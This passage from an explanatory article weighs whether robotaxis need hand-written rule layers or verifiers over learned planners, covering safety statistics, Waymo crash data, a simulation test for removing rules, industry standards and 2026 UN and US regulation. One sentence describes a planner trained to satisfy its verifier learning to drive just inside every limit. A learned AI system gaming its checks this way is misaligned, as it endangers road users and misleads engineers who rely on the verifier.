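A share of 5 per cent is not pessimistic, since the end-to-end models that Xiong and colleagues tested had missed the other road user in more than a tenth of their collisions. Those were research models on recorded drives, so a robotaxi with lidar and radar should do better. But someone has to measure how much better, and the companies have not published that figure.

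The same calculation shows how the value of a verifier changes as planners improve. Over 100 million miles, the planner in the example makes 10,000 dangerous proposals, 500 of them involving an object that perception has missed. Suppose engineers make the planner ten or a hundred times better at dealing with objects it can detect, and leave perception alone:

| Planner | Dangerous trajectories followed, no verifier | Dangerous trajectories followed, with verifier |
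|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | 510 |
| Ten times better with detected objects | 1,450 | 501 |
| A hundred times better with detected objects | 595 | 500 |

The verifier removes 95 per cent of the danger with the original planner, but 16 per cent with the best one. A good enough planner could therefore make this verifier nearly redundant even if the planner's estimates of uncertainty did not improve, though perception errors would still cause 500 failures. A verifier with its own sensors would remain much more useful because it could also catch some of those failures.

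The verifier's miss rate is hard to measure too. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses no more than 1 in 1,000 dangerous trajectories, engineers need to test it on about 3,000 of them without a miss. The planner would take 30 million miles to produce that many. Engineers could instead invent dangerous trajectories, such as ones that drive straight into a parked car, but these are easier to catch than the mistakes a good planner makes in a confusing scene.

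### What miles on the road can show

A company could avoid these calculations by driving far enough to measure the risk directly. Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, worked out how far that would be in *Driving to Safety*. Their benchmark was the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a fleet has a true rate of $\lambda$ deaths per mile, the probability that it covers $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. For 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below the benchmark, that probability must be at most 5 per cent:

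$$n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} = \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles without a driver. With no deaths, that distance would support a claim of fewer than 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit still above the benchmark. A single death raises the distance needed to show a rate below the benchmark from 275 million to about 435 million miles. The result also depends on whether the count includes every fatal crash or only deaths the software caused. Only the first would include a January 2025 crash in San Francisco, in which a speeding car struck a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another.

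Even 275 million miles would show only that the cars are no worse than the average American driver, and that average includes drunk driving and driving on rural highways. Robotaxis have driven mostly in cities, where speeds are lower.

Less serious crashes are more common, so their rates can be compared after fewer miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, with a confidence interval from 39 to 99 per cent. This is good evidence that the whole system is safer than human drivers in those cities. It doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the rule layer, and it covers few of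 the rare events that a rule layer is meant to prevent.

Karunakaran and colleagues write that each software change undermines the safety evidence collected so far, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had also argued. If every release reset the count of relevant miles to zero, a fleet that drives two million miles a week and gets a new release every 13 weeks would never have more than 26 million.

A complete reset seems too strict, because most of the software stays the same. Carrying over every mile seems too generous, because Waymo's release of August 2025 made its cars start passing school buses. An engineer could compromise by giving old miles partial credit. If each release keeps a share $w$ of the credit from before, the total settles at

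$$\frac{26 \text{ million}}{1-w}$$

just before each new release. With half credit that is 52 million miles. With 90 per cent credit it is 260 million, still short of 275 million. No experiment determines $w$, so the company has to argue for a value by showing what changed and what did not. Parts that stay fixed help with that argument, and a small verifier is the easiest part to leave alone.

### Arguments for taking the rules out

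Critics of rule layers have a good case, and some of it comes from experiments with rules.

Rules can cause crashes by making a car brake needlessly. Suppose a verifier orders a needless hard stop once in 1,000 miles, and a following driver hits the car in one of every 1,000 such stops. That is one crash per million miles, which could offset all the crashes the verifier prevents. Passengers also lose patience with needless braking, and some will drive themselves instead, at greater risk. These harms depend on the rule's threshold and fallback. Mosaic, for example, reduced emergency stops by trying a second planner first. Removing the rules would not eliminate needless braking, because a learned planner can also brake for no visible reason. Engineers should delete a rule if it still causes more harm than it prevents after they have tuned it.

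Hand-written rules can also conflict with each other, and one such conflict caused Waymo's school-bus violations. A network has to trade one aim against another too, but its trade-offs are encoded in its weights, where nobody can list them or check them in pairs. The risk of conflict is a reason to keep the list of rules short. Ten rules have only 45 pairs, which a team can review by hand, and ranking the rules determines what the car does when it can't satisfy them all.

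A lawful trajectory can also be dangerous. A verifier that checks only the law would let a car pass a line of parked cars at the speed limit even as a ball rolls out between two of them. It might also forbid a car stopped at a red light from edging forward, even when that is the only way to let an ambulance through. These cases are a reason not to treat a verifier's approval as proof of safety, but they aren't a reason to remove the verifier, because the safety case relies on it only to exclude certain bad trajectories. The danger grows if engineers train the planner to satisfy the verifier, because the planner may then learn to drive just inside every limit, including limits that the designers set carelessly.

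A more practical objection to hand-written rules is that they need upkeep, because traffic law changes and differs between countries and states. Even the UN's rules for driver-assistance systems, in the text on EUR-Lex, recognise that a system might not fully comply with traffic rules because they are so complex and varied. The UN rules rely on the driver to comply where the system doesn't, but a robotaxi has no driver.

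When traffic law changes, a learned network has to be updated just as hand-written rules do, and updating the network may be harder. If Texas changed its school-bus law tomorrow, every existing recorded drive would show people following the old law. Engineers could edit a hand-written rule in an afternoon, though they would still have to test it. Rules based on physics need much less upkeep because stopping distance does not change at a border, so the need for upkeep is a stronger objection to traffic rules than to a collision check.

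The strongest argument for removing the rules is that learned planners do useful things no rule describes. GIGAFLOW's planner learned to yield and merge without a right-of-way rule, and the learned planner in Look's tests accelerated to escape a car that was steering at it. A verifier programmed to require braking in that situation might have vetoed the escape and caused a crash.

A rule layer only has to reject bad driving, so it can permit good driving without a description of what makes it good. A verifier that checks for predicted collisions would accept an escape maneuver if its forecast was right. The forecast will sometimes be wrong, however, and the verifier will then reject a plan that is better than the fallback. Good test results can justify trusting the planner in such cases, but only for events common enough to appear in the tests. Ten million miles of good results are weak evidence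 about a danger that occurs once in 100 million miles, and an explicit limit is more useful there.

These replies apply to some rules more than others. A collision check with its own sensors takes little work to maintain and covers cases that test mileage cannot. A long list of preferences about lane position and smoothness contains conflicts, goes out of date quickly and prevents few crashes, so handing those preferences to a learned planner is less risky.

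### A test for removal

Engineers can find out what a rule layer contributes by letting it log its vetoes without enforcing them. They should do this in simulation, since on a real street they would be letting the crash happen. The procedure could work like this:

1. Run the learned planner through a large set of scenes with the verifier recording its decisions.
2. At each veto, save the state of the simulation and continue it twice, once with the planner's trajectory and once with the fallback.
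3. Count the crashes that only the fallback avoids, the crashes that only the fallback causes, and the vetoes that make no difference.
4. Weight each scene by how often it occurs on the road.

Suppose the verifier issues one veto per 10,000 miles and 1 per cent of vetoes prevent a crash. The rule layer then prevents one crash per million miles, or about 100 a year for a fleet that drives two million miles a week. Removing the layer would raise the fleet's crash rate by one per million miles, which is about half the rate of police-reported crashes among US drivers.

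In the same log, 99 of every 100 vetoes prevented no crash, which a critic could cite as evidence that the layer is useless. Whether those vetoes did harm depends on how often the fallback causes a crash. If it causes one in every 500 vetoes, the layer causes 0.2 crashes per million miles, and its net benefit falls from 1 to 0.8 crashes prevented per million miles. If it causes one in every 100 vetoes, the net benefit is zero.

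Ten million simulated miles would give 1,000 vetoes and about ten prevented crashes, which is too few for a precise estimate because the 95 per cent interval around ten runs from about 5 to 18. Engineers would need more miles to show that a layer is unnecessary. To support a claim that it prevents less than one crash per 100 million miles, they would have to simulate about 300 million miles and find that none of the roughly 30,000 vetoes prevented a crash. GIGAFLOW's training covered more miles than that, but it did not simulate realistic camera and lidar data, which takes far more computation.

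A simulator with perfect perception would make the planner, and a verifier that shares the planner's perception, look better than they are, because neither would have to deal with missed objects. Simulated drivers also have to react to the car as real drivers would. If they always brake in time for the planner's mistakes, the vetoes will wrongly appear unnecessary in the log.

Ordinary scenes also contain few emergencies. To find more, Karunakaran and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a simulated pedestrian to create difficult situations for a collision-avoidance system at a crossing. At each step, the pedestrian earned a reward of 2 if the car was closer than the RSS safe distance and lost 2 if it was farther away. Over up to 10,000 runs, the pedestrian shifted from walking randomly towards creating the situations the system handled worst.

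Such a search is good at finding failures but bad at estimating how often they happen. The pedestrian could change speed at every step and run at up to 10 metres per second, about as fast as an Olympic sprinter, so engineers would have to estimate how common each scene is before using it to calculate a crash rate. They might still decide to keep the verifier if it alone prevents a death in a single plausible scene.

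The count should include broken laws as well as crashes. The Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026 hit nobody, so a veto there would have seemed needless if only crashes counted. The scenes should also include cities, weather and vehicles missing from the planner's training data, where the planner is most likely to need correcting.

Testing the rules one at a time is more useful than testing the whole layer. Engineers may find that the layer prevents accidents almost entirely through its collision check, and that a lane-position rule never prevents one. They would have to repeat the test after each retraining, since the retrained planner makes different mistakes.

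### What the standards ask for

Four industry standards bear on these choices. None of them requires hand-written rules in the car.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that ISO 26262 does not, those from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. It classifies situations as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. Engineers must reduce the risk in known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones. A rule layer can reduce risk by restricting what a function may do, but better perception or a smaller operating area can also reduce it.

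UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products whose drafting Koopman led, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It lists at length the topics the safety case must address, but doesn't set a pass mark for driving or prescribe a design. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies similar reasoning to the trained parts of a vehicle. Engineers must argue that the training data, the tests and the surrounding design are adequate, and they can use a monitor outside the network as one protective measure.

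| Standard | What the company must show | How a rule layer can help |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Development evidence that matches the danger from faults | Carries the strictest requirements in place of the planner |
| ISO 21448 | Acceptable risk from the system's limitations | Restricts the planner where it is known to be weak |
| UL 4600 | A complete safety case that an independent assessor has reviewed | Supports some claims with proofs and full tests |
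| ISO/PAS 8800 | A safety argument for trained components | Limits the effect of a network's errors |

A company can leave out the rule layer, but it then has to replace the evidence the layer would have provided. This is especially difficult under ISO 26262, because the learned planner would have to meet the strictest requirements alone.

### What the law requires

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, in two versions. One is UN Regulation 185, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation. According to Inside Global Tech, such regulations bind the countries that apply them, including Japan and the members of the EU. The other version is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Each of these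 countries decides whether to put it into national law.

Both versions require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) describes them as technology-neutral. The manufacturer must submit a safety case and run an audited safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the system's life. It must also combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and keep monitoring its cars after approval. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) adds that simulators and other test environments must meet strict criteria for credibility. A company that used simulated vetoes to justify removing its rule layer would have to satisfy those criteria.

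The cars must obey traffic law, avoid collisions and have a safe fallback. A manufacturer could try to meet all three requirements with a network alone. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. Approval therefore depends heavily on what each authority finds convincing. An assessor who has never approved a driverless car may well prefer a verifier they can read in a day to a long report on a network's average performance.

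Some details are also not yet final. In September 2026 the forum's working party was reviewing revisions to the guidance on interpreting the rules, according to another report on GlobalAutoRegs. UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after adoption, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. National versions may be stricter. China's representative said in January that its regulation would build on the UN draft with additional, more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

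The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force in May 2026, as Inside Global Tech notes. The regulator, NHTSA, can investigate defects and press for recalls, as it did with Waymo, but it does so after cars are on the road. In a March 2026 report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) listed three new rulemakings on automated vehicles, none of which concerns how the software chooses a trajectory. They would adapt the standards for lights, for windscreen wipers and defrosters, and for gear-shift locks to vehicles without manual controls.

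Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes an NHTSA plan to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and test them. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants standards so objective that a manufacturer can "know with certainty" whether a vehicle meets them. He aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

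Congress has considered a bill closer to the UN's approach. The SELF DRIVE Act would require a safety case for each version of an automated driving system, according to PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a summary of the bill. If "version" included every software release, the company would have to explain with each update why its old evidence still applied, which would settle part of the argument about updates. Smart Cities Dive reports that manufacturers could certify their own safety cases under the January draft. In February, members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 12 to 11 to advance the bill, according to Briceno's *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (2026).

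Proofs and tests of a rule layer count as evidence in a safety case, whereas a driving test counts only the car's behaviour. A learned planner that stops for a bus during the test passes whether or not anything checks its trajectories. Because no practical set of tests can include the rare scenes in which the rule layer matters most, a company might drop the layer and still pass, though the test would itself be a hand-written rule, applied before release.

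The US requirement most like an onboard safety layer is a 2024 rule for ordinary cars, which requires automatic emergency braking on new passenger vehicles from September 2029. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying it to September 2031. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the system would have to intervene at up to 90 miles per hour for a vehicle ahead and up to 45 for a pedestrian. Morrison's reason for the delay was that the technology had not progressed as much as expected. The rule sets the speeds at which the system must work, and manufacturers can choose whether a formula or a network decides when to brake.
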